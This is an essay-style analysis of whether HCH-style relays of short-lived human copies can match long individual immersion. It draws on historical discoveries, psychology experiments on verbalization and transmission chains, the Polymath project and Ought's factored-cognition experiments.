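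Objections from other people helped keep the problem open. Zweig (2010), in *1770*, translates a letter to the philosopher Johann Lambert in which Kant says he replied late because what Lambert had written was so important. Lambert later objected to the view in Kant's dissertation that time is only a form of human perception, arguing that changes are real, so time must be real too. Kant answered this objection in the *Critique*.

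Teaching took up much of Kant's week, and in 1772 he added a new course on anthropology. In Zweig's *1772*, he tells Herz that thinking about the book has kept him from writing letters even in his leisure hours. Some loose notes and students' lecture transcripts survive from the 1770s. Kant later told Moses Mendelssohn that the *Critique* was the product of about twelve years' reflection, but that he had written it up in four or five months. If so, much of the system was only in his head until near the end, and no successor could have taken it over.

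But the surviving documents are too sparse to show how Kant spent those years. He may have needed to keep a whole system in mind while he adjusted its parts, or he may have tried one approach after another and discarded most of them. His achievement is also harder to judge than that of Poincaré, whose proofs mathematicians can check. Philosophers still disagree about whether Kant answered the question he put to Herz.

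### Gettier's three pages

Some philosophical results are much easier to check. Many philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief: a person knows that P if P is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier refuted this definition in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, a paper of about three pages.

In one of Gettier's examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge because it is true only by luck.

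HCH seems well suited to finding such an example. Deliberators could independently invent thousands of short stories and check each against the three conditions. But a short result can still be hard to notice. In 1948 Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. This can serve as a counterexample to the same definition, but it did not lead philosophers to abandon the definition.

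It is unclear how long Gettier worked on the problem, so his paper doesn't prove that a breakthrough can be quick. He also refuted a theory without offering a new one, and philosophers still have not agreed on a replacement. Finding a counterexample may need much less immersion than building a system like Kant's.

### A diary of ideas

Most stories about discoveries were told years later. The physicists and writers in the diary research mentioned earlier instead reported their best idea every evening. Gable, Hopper and Schooler (2019), in *When the Muses Strike*, followed 98 of them for two weeks in one study and 87 for one week in another.

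About a fifth of ideas came while people were doing and thinking about other things, and such ideas were more common when people had been stuck. In the first study, 26% of ideas about problems at an impasse came this way, compared with 14% of ideas about problems on which people were making steady progress. The figures in the second study were 20% and 9%. So ideas like the one Poincaré had on the omnibus were not rare, but even people who were stuck had most of their ideas while working or thinking about the problem.

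Gable and colleagues also asked people to rate their ideas again, six months later in the first study and three months later in the second. People initially rated ideas that came with an "aha!" as more important than their other ideas, by 0.97 points on a seven-point scale in the first study and 0.68 in the second. By the follow-up, ratings of "aha!" ideas had fallen about three-quarters of a point more than ratings of other ideas. This removed most or all of the difference, so people seem to overrate sudden ideas on the day they have them.

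The diaries can't show whether the ideas depended on long immersion, because participants didn't report how many months or years they had spent on each problem. Few of the ideas could have been breakthroughs on the scale of the theory of natural selection.

### Legends and famous successes

Memory and retelling both make discoveries look more sudden than they were. When Gruber asked historians, psychologists and mathematicians what they remembered of Poincaré's essay, nearly all mentioned the step of the bus. Gruber divides the story into seven episodes, and only three involve an idea that arrives all at once. The chemist August Kekulé described his reverie about dancing atoms in 1890, more than 30 years after it happened. Sigmund Freud wrote that the secret of dreams had revealed itself to him on 24 July 1895, but he had already explained much of the theory to his fiancée in 1882.

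This bias towards suddenness hides earlier work, so correcting it helps critics of HCH, but another bias favours them. Nearly all researchers in science and philosophy spend years in their field, whether or not they make a discovery, so long immersion would appear in most success stories even if it contributed little. To measure its effect, historians would have to compare people who worked on the same problem for different lengths of time, including those who failed.

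One well-documented exception would refute the claim that new representations always need years of work on the problem. Poincaré's case comes close, since he went from Fuchs's paper to non-Euclidean geometry in less than two months. Critics can reply that his immersion began with his mathematical training, but that changes the claim to one about how much a person must know beforehand, and the copies in HCH start with everything the person knows.

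### What the years provided

Long immersion gives people time to do several things, and only some of them require the same person throughout.

| | Poincaré | Darwin | Kant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the field | Mostly before 1880 | Mainly geology, during the voyage | Mostly before 1770 |
| Waiting for evidence | None | Collecting specimens and having experts classify them | None |
| Failed attempts | 15 days on a false conjecture, and later difficulties | Several theories in 15 months | Unknown, but probably many |
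| Holding the whole problem in mind | Connecting number theory with differential equations | Combining fossils, geography and population growth | Fitting the parts of a system together |

Darwin could ask the ornithologist Gould about birds, so he didn't have to learn the whole field himself. *A Book That Shaped Science*, from Teachers College, Columbia University, reports that Gruber later regretted that his original study left out how Darwin used other people to find answers. HCH has no such experts, only copies of one person. If that person knows nothing about birds, one copy has to learn about them within a single episode, or several copies have to share the learning.

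Waiting for evidence doesn't require the same person either. The *Beagle* took almost five years to sail around the world, and someone else could have studied the specimens when it returned. A deliberator may be able to run an experiment that takes a few days, but longer experiments would need a relay of deliberators.

HCH should get through failed attempts quickly if they don't depend on one another. Poincaré spent 15 days trying to prove that his functions didn't exist before he found that they did. Two groups of copies could have started on opposite sides of the question on the first day. Darwin's attempts are harder to divide up because each theory grew out of problems with earlier ones, so they would need a chain of deliberators with good notes.

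Holding the whole problem in mind is the only thing that clearly requires the same person throughout, and it is hard to tell from the historical cases how long that person must hold it. Darwin may have needed 15 months to bring the right facts together in his mind, and then only an afternoon reading Malthus to combine them. If so, a successor with good notes might absorb the facts faster. But Darwin may instead have needed the 15 months to learn which facts mattered, and that knowledge would be harder to pass on.

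In 1844 Darwin wrote an essay of about 230 pages on natural selection and left a letter asking his wife to pay an editor to publish it if he died. He expected the editor to improve and enlarge it using his notes and the passages he had marked in his books. So he believed somebody else could finish the work, but by then he had known the central idea for almost six years.

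## What thinkers can and cannot put into words

Darwin could leave his theory to an editor because its central idea was already on paper. The argument's third premise, that people can't hand over what they build up through immersion, is mainly about an earlier stage, when someone has worked hard on a problem but hasn't yet had the idea. A deliberator whose episode ends at that stage has to put its half-finished thinking into words, because copies share only what they write. Psychologists have studied how putting thoughts into words partway through a puzzle affects people.

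### Notes in the middle of a puzzle

Verbal overshadowing is when putting something into words makes people worse at it. In earlier research by Jonathan Schooler, people who described a face they had seen were worse at recognising it afterwards. *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) tested whether insight suffers in the same way.

In one experiment, researchers gave students six minutes for each of six insight puzzles and interrupted them after two minutes. For the next minute and a half, some students wrote down everything they could remember about how they had been trying to solve the puzzle, while others did a crossword. The students who wrote solved 35.6% of the puzzles and the crossword group 45.8%. A second experiment added a group who worked without interruption, in case the crossword had helped as a break. The students who wrote solved 37.3%, the crossword group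 47.5% and the uninterrupted group 51.2%, so the break doesn't explain the difference.

However, part of the difference arose before anyone had written a word.

| Experiment and group | Solved in the first two minutes | Share of the remaining puzzles solved later |
|---|---|---|
| First, notes | 15.3% | 24% |
| First, crossword | 21.7% | 31% |
| Second, notes | 15.9% | 26% |
| Second, crossword | 19.5% | 35% |
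| Second, no interruption | 22.0% | 37% |

The students knew from the start that they would have to write notes, and Schooler and colleagues suggest that this led some of them to put their thoughts into words as they went along. Deliberators in HCH also know that they will have to write something. But a deliberator stops after writing, so it doesn't matter if writing makes it worse at the puzzle. Only the difference in the first two minutes is evidence against a relay, and that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

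For a relay, the usefulness of the notes to the next person matters more. In the second experiment, a few students wrote down the correct answer to one puzzle without recognising it. Someone else reading those notes might have recognised it, but the experimenters didn't give them to anyone else to work from, so they couldn't measure how useful the notes were.

*Getting Insight by Talking to Others* (Kiyokawa and Dienes, 2019) came closer to a hand-over. Participants spent five minutes trying to form a T from four pieces, wrote about 100 words in three minutes, and then worked for another ten minutes with a hint. Three of the 11 who wrote a record for themselves solved the puzzle, as did 5 of the 12 who wrote instructions for other participants and 8 of the 11 who wrote about their hobbies. The odds of success were five times as high for the hobby group as for the other two groups combined,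 but with so few people the 95% interval runs from 1.03 to 24.29. The experiment was too small to show whether writing for others does less harm than writing for oneself, and again nobody tried to solve the puzzle from the instructions.

The content of the notes may matter too. Kiyokawa and Dienes describe an earlier study in which people who listed approaches they thought were wrong, as advice for others, went on to do better than people who wrote about their interests. A list of failures is one of the first things a successor would want, so at least some useful notes need not harm the writer.

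### Talking while working

In two further experiments, Schooler and colleagues had students think aloud the whole time and prompted them whenever they fell silent for 15 seconds. Kiyokawa and Dienes calculate that in the first experiment, talking lowered the success rate by 25 percentage points on insight puzzles and by about 5 on ordinary problems. In the second, the differences were 35 points and less than 2. *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework*, a review of related research, gives the usual explanation: talking draws attention to a puzzle's obvious features, which are easy to describe, and this makes it harder to notice fainter associations that could lead to the solution.

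These figures probably exaggerate the effect. For the two experiments, Schooler and colleagues chose the three insight puzzles where note-taking had previously seemed most harmful, and part of that apparent harm may have been luck. They also told some students that they might be stuck in one way of seeing the puzzle and should try another. This advice didn't help with insight puzzles, which is further evidence that people can't restructure a problem just because they're told to.

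Other researchers found no such effect. *Verbalization and problem solving* (2010), by Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, reports that Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg gave Duncker's candle problem to 34 people who thought aloud and 18 who worked silently, and found no difference. Weisberg later found none on three other insight puzzles, with 55 people in each group. Gilhooly and colleagues also point out that at least two of Schooler's three insight puzzles involved shapes or physical objects, while the ordinary problems were mostly verbal. Talking might therefore interfere with picturing things rather than with insight.

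To separate the two, they gave 80 students 32 problems, eight each of spatial insight, verbal insight, spatial ordinary and verbal ordinary problems. Half the students thought aloud. They did worse than the other half on 14 of the 16 spatial problems but only 3 of the 16 verbal ones, and on 9 of the 16 insight problems and 8 of the 16 ordinary ones. This suggests that having to talk hinders people who think in pictures, whether or not the problem needs an insight.

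But the experiment doesn't rule out a special effect on insight. Kiyokawa and Dienes calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results are if the effect exists than if it doesn't. In Schooler's third experiment, the harm to insight puzzles was 20 points greater than the harm to ordinary problems. Scaled down from six minutes per problem to four, that difference would be about 13 points. Gilhooly and colleagues observed a difference of 4 points. The Bayes factor was 0.92, so the results fit both possibilities about equally well. Kiyokawa and Dienes (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, reanalysed other experiments with Bayes factors and concluded that some researchers had been wrong to report that there was no effect. Their published abstract gives no overall estimate of the effect's size, so it is mainly a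 reason not to read too much into the failures to find one.

The largest difference comes from Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025), in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*. They gave each of 120 students in Milan one problem and up to ten minutes to solve it. The insight problem showed a deer made of five lines, and the solver had to move one line so that the deer looked in another direction. The ordinary problem was a sum in which letters stood for numbers.

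| | Silent | Thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | 57% | 13% |
| Letter sum | 30% | 80% |

With 30 people in each group, these differences are much too large to be due to chance. But of the two problems, only the deer is a picture, so Gilhooly's explanation fits the results as well as one based on insight. The students who talked also had to explain their procedure. Psychologists who use the thinking-aloud method normally avoid asking for explanations because explaining changes how people think, and explaining each step may have helped so many people with the sum. Macchi and colleagues limit their claim to forced, continuous talk. They cite other research in which people who talked spontaneously did no worse, and people who kept repeating a string of numbers did better.

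Having to talk all the time probably makes some puzzles harder, especially those that people solve by picturing something. It also makes some step-by-step problems easier. How much these effects matter for HCH depends on how often its deliberators have to write.

### How often a deliberator has to write

A deliberator can think silently and write only at the end. If good notes take three minutes, that is less than 1% of an eight-hour working day but 20% of a 15-minute episode. The deliberator also has to write out every question to another copy. Ten questions spread over a working day come about 48 minutes apart, which leaves long stretches for silent thought, but in a 15-minute episode they come every 90 seconds. Schooler's students had more uninterrupted time than that before they made their notes, and writing so often is close to thinking aloud.

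In very short episodes, writing messages could do the same harm as talking while working. Ought's plan for human workers would shorten the silent stretches further, because each worker works only until they ask their first sub-question. A designer could avoid most of the problem by giving deliberators a day, or by asking some of them to return an answer without sending any questions.

### Before and after the idea

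People find it much easier to describe an insight once they have had it. In *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, Nasvytis and Fan (2026) recorded 189 people thinking aloud as they worked on five matchstick equations. One group's equations all needed the same kind of move, while the other group's each needed a different kind. The first group's estimated chance of success rose from 32% on the first equation to 75% on the fifth, while the second group's stayed between 32% and 39%.

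After their first success, people in the first group also talked more and increasingly named the type of problem. They could put reusable ideas into words, much as a single sentence about colours conveys the solution to the mutilated checkerboard. Everyone in this experiment talked, so it doesn't show whether talking made the first insight harder to reach.

A computer program could also tell people's speech during their first success from their speech during earlier failures more often than chance. But the recordings of successes included the moment of solution and everything after it, so this result doesn't show that people could have described the idea a minute before it came. Nasvytis and Fan themselves think that whatever leads up to an insight may remain hard to put into words.

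A relay therefore loses least if one deliberator hands over to the next just after an insight, and most if the handover comes just before one. A deliberator can't easily choose the right moment, since the warmth ratings suggest that people often don't feel an insight coming. The loss is minor if the half-formed state takes only a few minutes to rebuild. It would be serious if the state had taken months to form, but nobody has run an experiment on that.

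### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Among alignment researchers, the best-known example of thinking that can't be put into words is that of Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who filled notebooks with results and often couldn't say how he had found them. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a post on an alignment forum, retells the story of a puzzle a friend gave him. On a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to the right. The task is to find n and x for a street of 50 to 500 houses. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that gives the answer for every such street, whatever its length. He said he knew immediately that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

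This particular answer can be reached in small steps. Setting the two totals equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2, which is the same as

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

So (2n + 1)/(2x) must be very close to √2. The continued fraction for √2 is

1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)))

Stopping at successive points gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on, and every second fraction solves the equation. The one in the required range is 577/408, so n = 288 and x = 204. HCH could also find this answer without algebra by having a different copy check each of the roughly 450 possible street lengths, but that would miss the general solution.

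Ramanujan's notebooks are better evidence for the objection. He compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of them new, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. As late as 2012, researchers found that short remarks in his papers concealed deep results. According to the post, explicit verbal reasoning can verify this work, but there is no reason to think it could have produced it, and no mathematician since has reasoned in Ramanujan's style.

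Whether this counts against HCH depends on what HCH has to match. If the person in HCH is Ramanujan, every copy has his gift. If it is an ordinary mathematician, the tree may well fall short of Ramanujan, but so would that mathematician after a lifetime of thought. So the example doesn't show that HCH misrepresents a person's own considered judgment. It is a serious objection to the post's actual subject, Christiano's more ambitious hope that HCH could come to know whatever another reasoner knows, even if that reasoner is an AI theorem prover that works the way Ramanujan did.

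*Intuition*, a post discussing Rohin Shah's version of the objection, denies that Ramanujan used a special kind of thought. People don't see how their brains produce "40" when they read 8 × 5, or how they work out where a ball will land, but they call a result intuition only when they can't explain it afterwards. On this view, every deliberator always relies on hidden steps, and HCH works fine with them.

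The difficulty is acquiring new abilities of this kind. People develop them by working through many examples, and if mastery takes about 10,000 hours, that is 1,250 eight-hour days. *Intuition* concludes that HCH can start with an expert but can't add much to what the expert's brain already does automatically. This is a better argument for the critics than the example of Ramanujan, because the same person could have gained these abilities with more time.

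### Skills that work only in one brain

Wei Dai made the objection more precise, and Christiano set out Dai's version in the comments under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Suppose a person has learned a good method for some task through practice, and the method is stored in the connections of their brain. They can't describe the method, and they can apply it only to inputs like those they learned from. If HCH divides the task so that no copy ever sees such an input, no copy can use the skill, even though every copy has it.

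This is most damaging for a version of HCH in which each person sees very little. One version in that discussion allows less than 100 bits of input, or about 12 characters of text. A square-by-square record of a chess position takes about 237 bits, because each of the 64 squares has 13 possible contents. Under that limit, no grandmaster in a tree of grandmasters could ever see a whole board. In ordinary HCH, deliberators can read several pages, so they can use any skill whose inputs fit in those pages. Christiano's example of a harder case is a scientist whose training helps only while they have an entire hypothesis in mind.

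Christiano's first reply is that people can distribute anything they can formalise, and that intuition only gets them to the same conclusions faster. Yudkowsky had used calculus as a counterexample. He asked how people who can learn algebra in a day, but not calculus, could ever invent an advanced method for training neural networks that depends on second derivatives. But some of calculus is easy to divide up. One of its rules is

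(fg)′ = f′g + fg′

Three copies can differentiate x² sin x without any of them knowing what a derivative is. One looks up the derivative of x², another looks up the derivative of sin x, and a third combines them into 2x sin x + x² cos x.

Christiano's reply is about using calculus, whereas Yudkowsky asked about inventing something. Somebody had to think of the rule before anyone could hand it out, and the third premise is about that earlier step. The reply does show that an insight can spread through HCH once someone has formalised it, which few critics would deny. Christiano also acknowledges a new risk, that people who apply rules they don't understand may not notice if the result is harmful.

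Another commenter objected that some thinking involves too much information to pass on. In the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan under a set of limits, one table contains everything needed for the next step, so a new person can take over at any point. A researcher, by contrast, also remembers which paths have failed and which seemed promising, and may not be able to compress this into notes. Christiano answered that many people could share the information, each responsible for one part of a theory. Somebody would still have to connect the parts. Among 100 parts there are 4,950 pairs, which HCH could easily check one by one if the copies knew what a useful connection looked like. Christiano said he could imagine exceptions for problems that need unusual creativity, or complex concepts that people have to handle intuitively.

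### Building the skill again

In his second reply, Christiano accepts that HCH may be unable to access a skill stored in someone's brain and would then have to develop it from scratch. For him, the real test is whether people who had never practised the skill could work out everything they need in a large enough tree. Facts about the world are a separate matter because HCH would have to get those by observation anyway.

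This is the right test for HCH as a definition, since the definition puts no limit on the number of copies. Arithmetic passes easily, because someone who doesn't know 8 × 5 can add five eights. But examples like this show only that people can replace a skill when they already know a slower method. Nobody knows a slower method for producing results like Ramanujan's, so it remains unclear whether his skill can be replaced.

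Anyone who wants to build something like HCH must also consider how much computation it would need. Christiano assumes that if HCH could simulate a computation in N steps, it could learn all the knowledge the computation contains in kN steps, where k is small. A reader of *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* doubted this. To understand a theorem prover, HCH might have to untangle an obscure algorithm and develop new theory to explain why it works, and the effort could grow much faster than N. If N is a million and k is 10, HCH needs ten million steps. If the number of steps grows with the square of N, it needs a trillion. If the number doubles each time N increases by one, a computation of only 300 steps would require more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

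The reader suggested a less demanding rule, under which HCH rejects anything it can't understand within its budget. That might keep out dangerous reasoning, but HCH would also lose whatever the rejected computation could do. HCH could at least study a theorem prover's program, but nobody has a program for Ramanujan's brain, so HCH would have only his results to work from.

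## Discoveries made by groups and by relays of people

The third premise says that people can't hand over what they build up through long work on a problem. Recordings of scientists at work show that they gain a good deal from sharing unfinished thoughts, which suggests that the premise has exceptions. But most of those scientists had years of experience, so the recordings can't show whether people with a few minutes or a day each could do the same. The evidence on that comes from relays, in which people take turns at one problem.

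### A laboratory meeting

In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar describes a year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. After four months of watching, reading grant proposals and talking to people, he concluded that many new ideas arose at the weekly meetings, where one scientist presented recent results and the others asked questions. He recorded these meetings and interviewed the presenter before and after each one. By the end of the year he had followed 19 research projects.

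Dunbar counted how often different people supplied the premises of a single inference in meetings at an HIV laboratory. This happened in 30% of inferences, and 12% involved more than two people. Most inferences therefore came from one person, but colleagues often changed the conclusions. At one talk, they narrowed, widened, replaced or rejected seven of the 11 conclusions that a researcher drew from five sets of results.

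At a meeting in another laboratory, the group arrived at a new concept. (Dunbar disguised the diseases and mechanisms to keep the laboratory anonymous.) A researcher had studied two kinds of immune cell in hamsters, one that causes heart disease and one that causes joint disease. Everyone had assumed that each kind is drawn to its own organ and starts the disease there, both through a single mechanism. But the researcher had found both kinds of cell in both organs.

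The laboratory director asked how this could happen, and the researcher didn't know. The director then asked what the two kinds of cell had in common that let them into the heart. This narrower question reminded the researcher of a colleague's experiments, which suggested that both kinds carried the same chemical modification. Others built an explanation on this, saw that it didn't cover all the results, and tried again. They ended up with two mechanisms, one that lets cells into an organ and another that starts the disease there, and applied this model to the corresponding human disease.

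These people passed on a series of spoken remarks, most of them only moments old, and no one person produced the whole chain of reasoning. This is good evidence that people can share half-finished thinking before anyone has had the idea. However, everybody in the room had heard the full presentation, and the researcher and the director already knew the project well, so at least two people understood the project as a whole. The recordings also leave out whatever people thought between meetings.

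According to Dunbar, such groups succeed partly because their members share a background but know slightly different things. HCH has less of this variety. A copy could recall the colleague's experiments only if the original person knew about them or the copy had read about them during its episode.

The researcher never mentioned the analogies, or that other people had done part of the reasoning, when Dunbar asked him over the next nine months how the discovery had come about. Dunbar (1997), in *"On-Line" Inductive Reasoning in Scientific Laboratories*, extended the work to eight laboratories and more than 50 hours of recordings, and found that scientists had forgotten key steps after two days. Accounts written decades later, such as Poincaré's, may therefore leave out other people's help and make a discovery look more like one person's work than it was.

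Dunbar also found that scientists make both major and minor conceptual changes with the same kinds of reasoning, such as analogy, classification and generalisation. A major change takes more of them, in repeated cycles. This supports the view that new concepts grow through many small steps, as Darwin's seems to have done.

### The first Polymath project

In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed on his blog that a large number of people try to solve a research problem together in public comments. He hoped for a solution that would not require any individual to think very hard, which is close to the hope behind HCH. Participants were supposed to post half-formed ideas rather than go away for a couple of weeks to work them out alone.

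Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem. In its first difficult case, the theorem is about strings of n symbols, each of which is 1, 2 or 3. Replacing every x in a template such as 1x3x with 1, then 2, then 3 gives the strings 1131, 1232 and 1333, which together are called a line. The theorem is that for any fraction δ > 0, however small, if n is large enough, then every collection of at least δ · 3ⁿ of the 3ⁿ strings contains a line. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had already proved this with advanced methods from another field. Gowers wanted a more elementary proof and suggested a way to look for one.

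Comments opened on 1 February, and 37 days later Gowers announced that the group had probably succeeded. By his and Michael Nielsen's count, 27 people had written about 800 comments, totalling 170,000 words. The group's proof did not follow the route Gowers had first suggested. They published it under the collective name D. H. J. Polymath.

The participants passed on everything in writing, and their comments averaged only about 210 words. So mathematicians can put a good deal of unfinished thinking into short messages that other mathematicians can use. But a few people, including Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields medalists, wrote most of the comments. They followed the whole discussion and wrote summaries for the others. Reading all the comments once at 250 words a minute would take more than 11 hours, and mathematics takes much longer to read than ordinary prose, so a deliberator with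 one day couldn't have kept up as they did.

Polymath also started from a theorem already known to be true, so it is a weaker test than a problem where nobody knows what to prove. Still, Polymath and Dunbar's recordings together are strong evidence that a discovery doesn't have to happen in one person's mind. Neither case shows that long immersion is unnecessary, since the main contributors had spent many years learning their fields. A critic of HCH can accept that ten experienced mathematicians think well together and still doubt that ten thousand people could replace them if each had to stop after a day.

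### Ten minutes each

Ought (2018) reports on two attempts to divide work among people who have only minutes each. One of them, Relay, corresponds to what Ought calls iteration. Each player spent ten minutes on a programming puzzle, then passed on the code and a shared document of notes. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. One player alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem.

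In Ought's interim figures, 98 people had signed up and made 281 contributions to 40 problems, about 47 hours of work in total, and had solved four of them. This is a poor result, but it doesn't show that relays can't solve the other 36. The average problem received seven contributions, or 70 minutes of work, which might not have been enough for one person either. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, and Ought had no control group of people who worked without interruption.

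The players' difficulties are more informative than the success rate. One player remembered opening a ten-page document and needing the whole ten minutes to read the problem and what others had tried. They made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But somebody had to understand enough of the problem to see that it needed such a test. Ought found that new players tended to try to make as much progress as possible themselves, and took several rounds to learn to prepare the work for the next person.

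In the longest relay, 41 players made substantial progress on one problem but never solved it, probably because nobody found a mistake in a single line of code. Ought had already warned that the chance of a failure somewhere grows with the number of workers. If each worker has a 2% chance of introducing a mistake that later workers miss, the chance of at least one such mistake among 41 workers is 1 − 0.98⁴¹, or about 56%. One person writing the whole program would at least remember which parts had been difficult.

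Ought's other experiment, Mosaic, used sub-questions instead of a chain. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of 7 to 10 people worked mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. They usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few.

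Ought thought that participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It thought the time limit had made people frantic, and became more hopeful about limiting the length of messages instead, for example to 400 characters. To save time, it introduced "oracles", participants with full background information who answer the sub-questions that would reveal least about whether the work can be divided. Because an oracle has all the background information, a success with one taking part would be weaker evidence for HCH.

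If a group takes ten times as long as one person, that is not an objection to HCH as a definition. Neither Relay nor Mosaic tested whether people can reach a new representation in short episodes. Their tasks would take one capable person less than two hours. Ought described the experiments as exploratory and doubted that they had reached the hardest part of factored cognition.

### Judging a film review in pieces

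Ought later moved from producing answers in pieces to checking them in pieces. Ought (2020) describes an experiment with film reviews from the critic Roger Ebert's website. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and those with quotations. A second expert chose quotations that counted against each step. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The claim passed only if every step passed.

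Ought analysed 49 such arguments, with an average of more than seven judgments for each step. The method classified 69% of the claims correctly. It still scored 55% when judges saw only the claim and were guessing, because Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the results. The evidence therefore raised the score by about 14 percentage points. With two other reasonable cut-offs, the full arguments scored 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method brittle.

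Some of the mistakes show how a text can lose its meaning when people divide it up. One review has a paragraph describing a series of small humiliations that the film's heroine suffers. No sentence in it calls the film good, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable. An expert who has read it knows this but can't prove it with a few short quotations. For another review, the false claim was that the film is about high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", which fits the claim. Only scattered details elsewhere in the review, such as one character's college degree, showed that they were adults.

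In these cases, the expert understood the whole review after a few minutes of reading but couldn't pass that understanding on. This supports the third premise on a very small scale. However, the judges could see quotations of only about 200 characters, while a review might have 5,000. A 15-minute deliberator could read the review itself. The same problem would return only with material too long to read in one episode, and Ought expected larger trees of claims to help.

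### A faster wheel

Psychologists who study culture use a relay called a transmission chain, in which each person tries to improve on the previous person's work. Maxime Derex and three colleagues ran a well-known example in Lille and published it in 2019. A wheel with four spokes rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which made 12⁴ = 20,736 possible arrangements. Students worked in chains of five, and each had five attempts to make the wheel faster. Each saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds.

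At the average speed of the first students' last attempts, the wheel takes about 29 seconds to reach the bottom. By the fifth student, this had fallen to about 25 seconds, and the best possible time was about 23. The chains had nearly found the best wheel without anyone in them understanding it much better. When the experimenters showed students pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, the fifth students did no better than the first.

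In half of the chains, students also passed on a written theory, which made little difference to the wheels' speed. Speed depends on how close the weights are to the centre and on whether the wheel starts off balanced, but most theories mentioned only one of these factors or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, because they mainly tried wheels that fitted the theory. Notes can therefore narrow a successor's search even when they are partly correct.

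Notes looked more useful in a later version of the experiment. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated it with 90 people in Gothenburg, in sessions of 20 to 35 minutes. The wheels again became faster, and this time the written theories also improved from the first person to the fourth. They got worse with the fifth, who knew that nobody would read them. People's scores on the test with pairs of wheels were unrelated to the quality of their theories or the speed of their wheels, so Högberg and colleagues consider it a flawed test of understanding.

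If they are right, both understanding and performance can improve along a chain. But neither version tests restructuring. The experimenters had already reduced the problem to four sliders, and participants could approach the best wheel through small adjustments. They did not have to come up with the wheel itself or discover that its weights mattered.

### Choosing whom to learn from

In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues used a task with a clearer idea to discover. People saw six images and had to put them into a hidden order. They could compare two images at a time, and the images swapped places if they were in the wrong order. People earned more for using fewer comparisons.

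Selection sort, a simple method, compares every pair of images in a fixed sequence, so six images always take 15 comparisons. A better method, gnome sort, compares neighbouring images and moves each one back until it no longer swaps, then continues from where that sweep began. If the images are already in order, this takes only five comparisons. But the next comparison depends on the result of the last one, which makes the method harder to explain and learn.

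The experiment had 3,450 participants in 20 populations, with 15 people in each of 12 generations. In half of the populations, people could see how well members of the previous generation had done and choose whom to learn from. In the other half, they couldn't see this. About 13% of the people in the first generation, who worked alone, discovered gnome sort. It became the main method in eight of the ten populations where people could choose, while selection sort dominated most of the others.

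Gnome sort was still hard to pass on. About 65% of the people who learned from a high performer did not become high performers. In a follow-up experiment, demonstrations helped people learn complex methods more than written descriptions did. A deliberator could record each step it took and send that as a demonstration, so this counts against relying on brief notes more than against HCH. A deliberator can also compare many copies' results and pass on the best, and this kind of selection kept gnome sort from disappearing.

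Thompson and colleagues also gave some people working alone 52 trials, as many as four generations had. These people did better than the populations without choice but worse than those with it. So a group can outperform one person who has more practice than any of its members. The group did far more work in total, but HCH has that advantage too. But some people found gnome sort by themselves within a single short session. The populations mainly preserved and spread a discovery that didn't need long immersion, so their success doesn't show that a relay could make a discovery that does need it.

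How often group members see one another's work also affects the solutions they find. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer (2018) had groups of three solve the travelling salesperson problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of points. Depending on the group, members saw their partners' solutions in every round, only in certain rounds, or never. Groups with constant contact had better average solutions than groups without contact, but found the best route less often because their members explored less. Groups with occasional contact had both advantages.

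HCH could imitate this by letting copies work separately before another copy compares their answers and sends the best to a new set of copies. This schedule would limit the harm from misleading notes, such as the partial theories about the wheel. However, Bernstein and colleagues' participants kept working on the same problem between contacts. A new copy would have the earlier solutions but not the experience of searching for them.

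### One person against a chain

In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) compared people who return to a problem with newcomers who inherit the work, which none of the incubation experiments described earlier did. They used a computer game about inventing tools. Players start with six materials and can combine up to four at a time, including repeats, which allows 209 combinations. Most combinations produce nothing, but some produce a new item that players can use in further combinations. With ten items, there are 1,000 possible combinations. Better tools eventually let players cut logs and decorate totem poles, which earn points.

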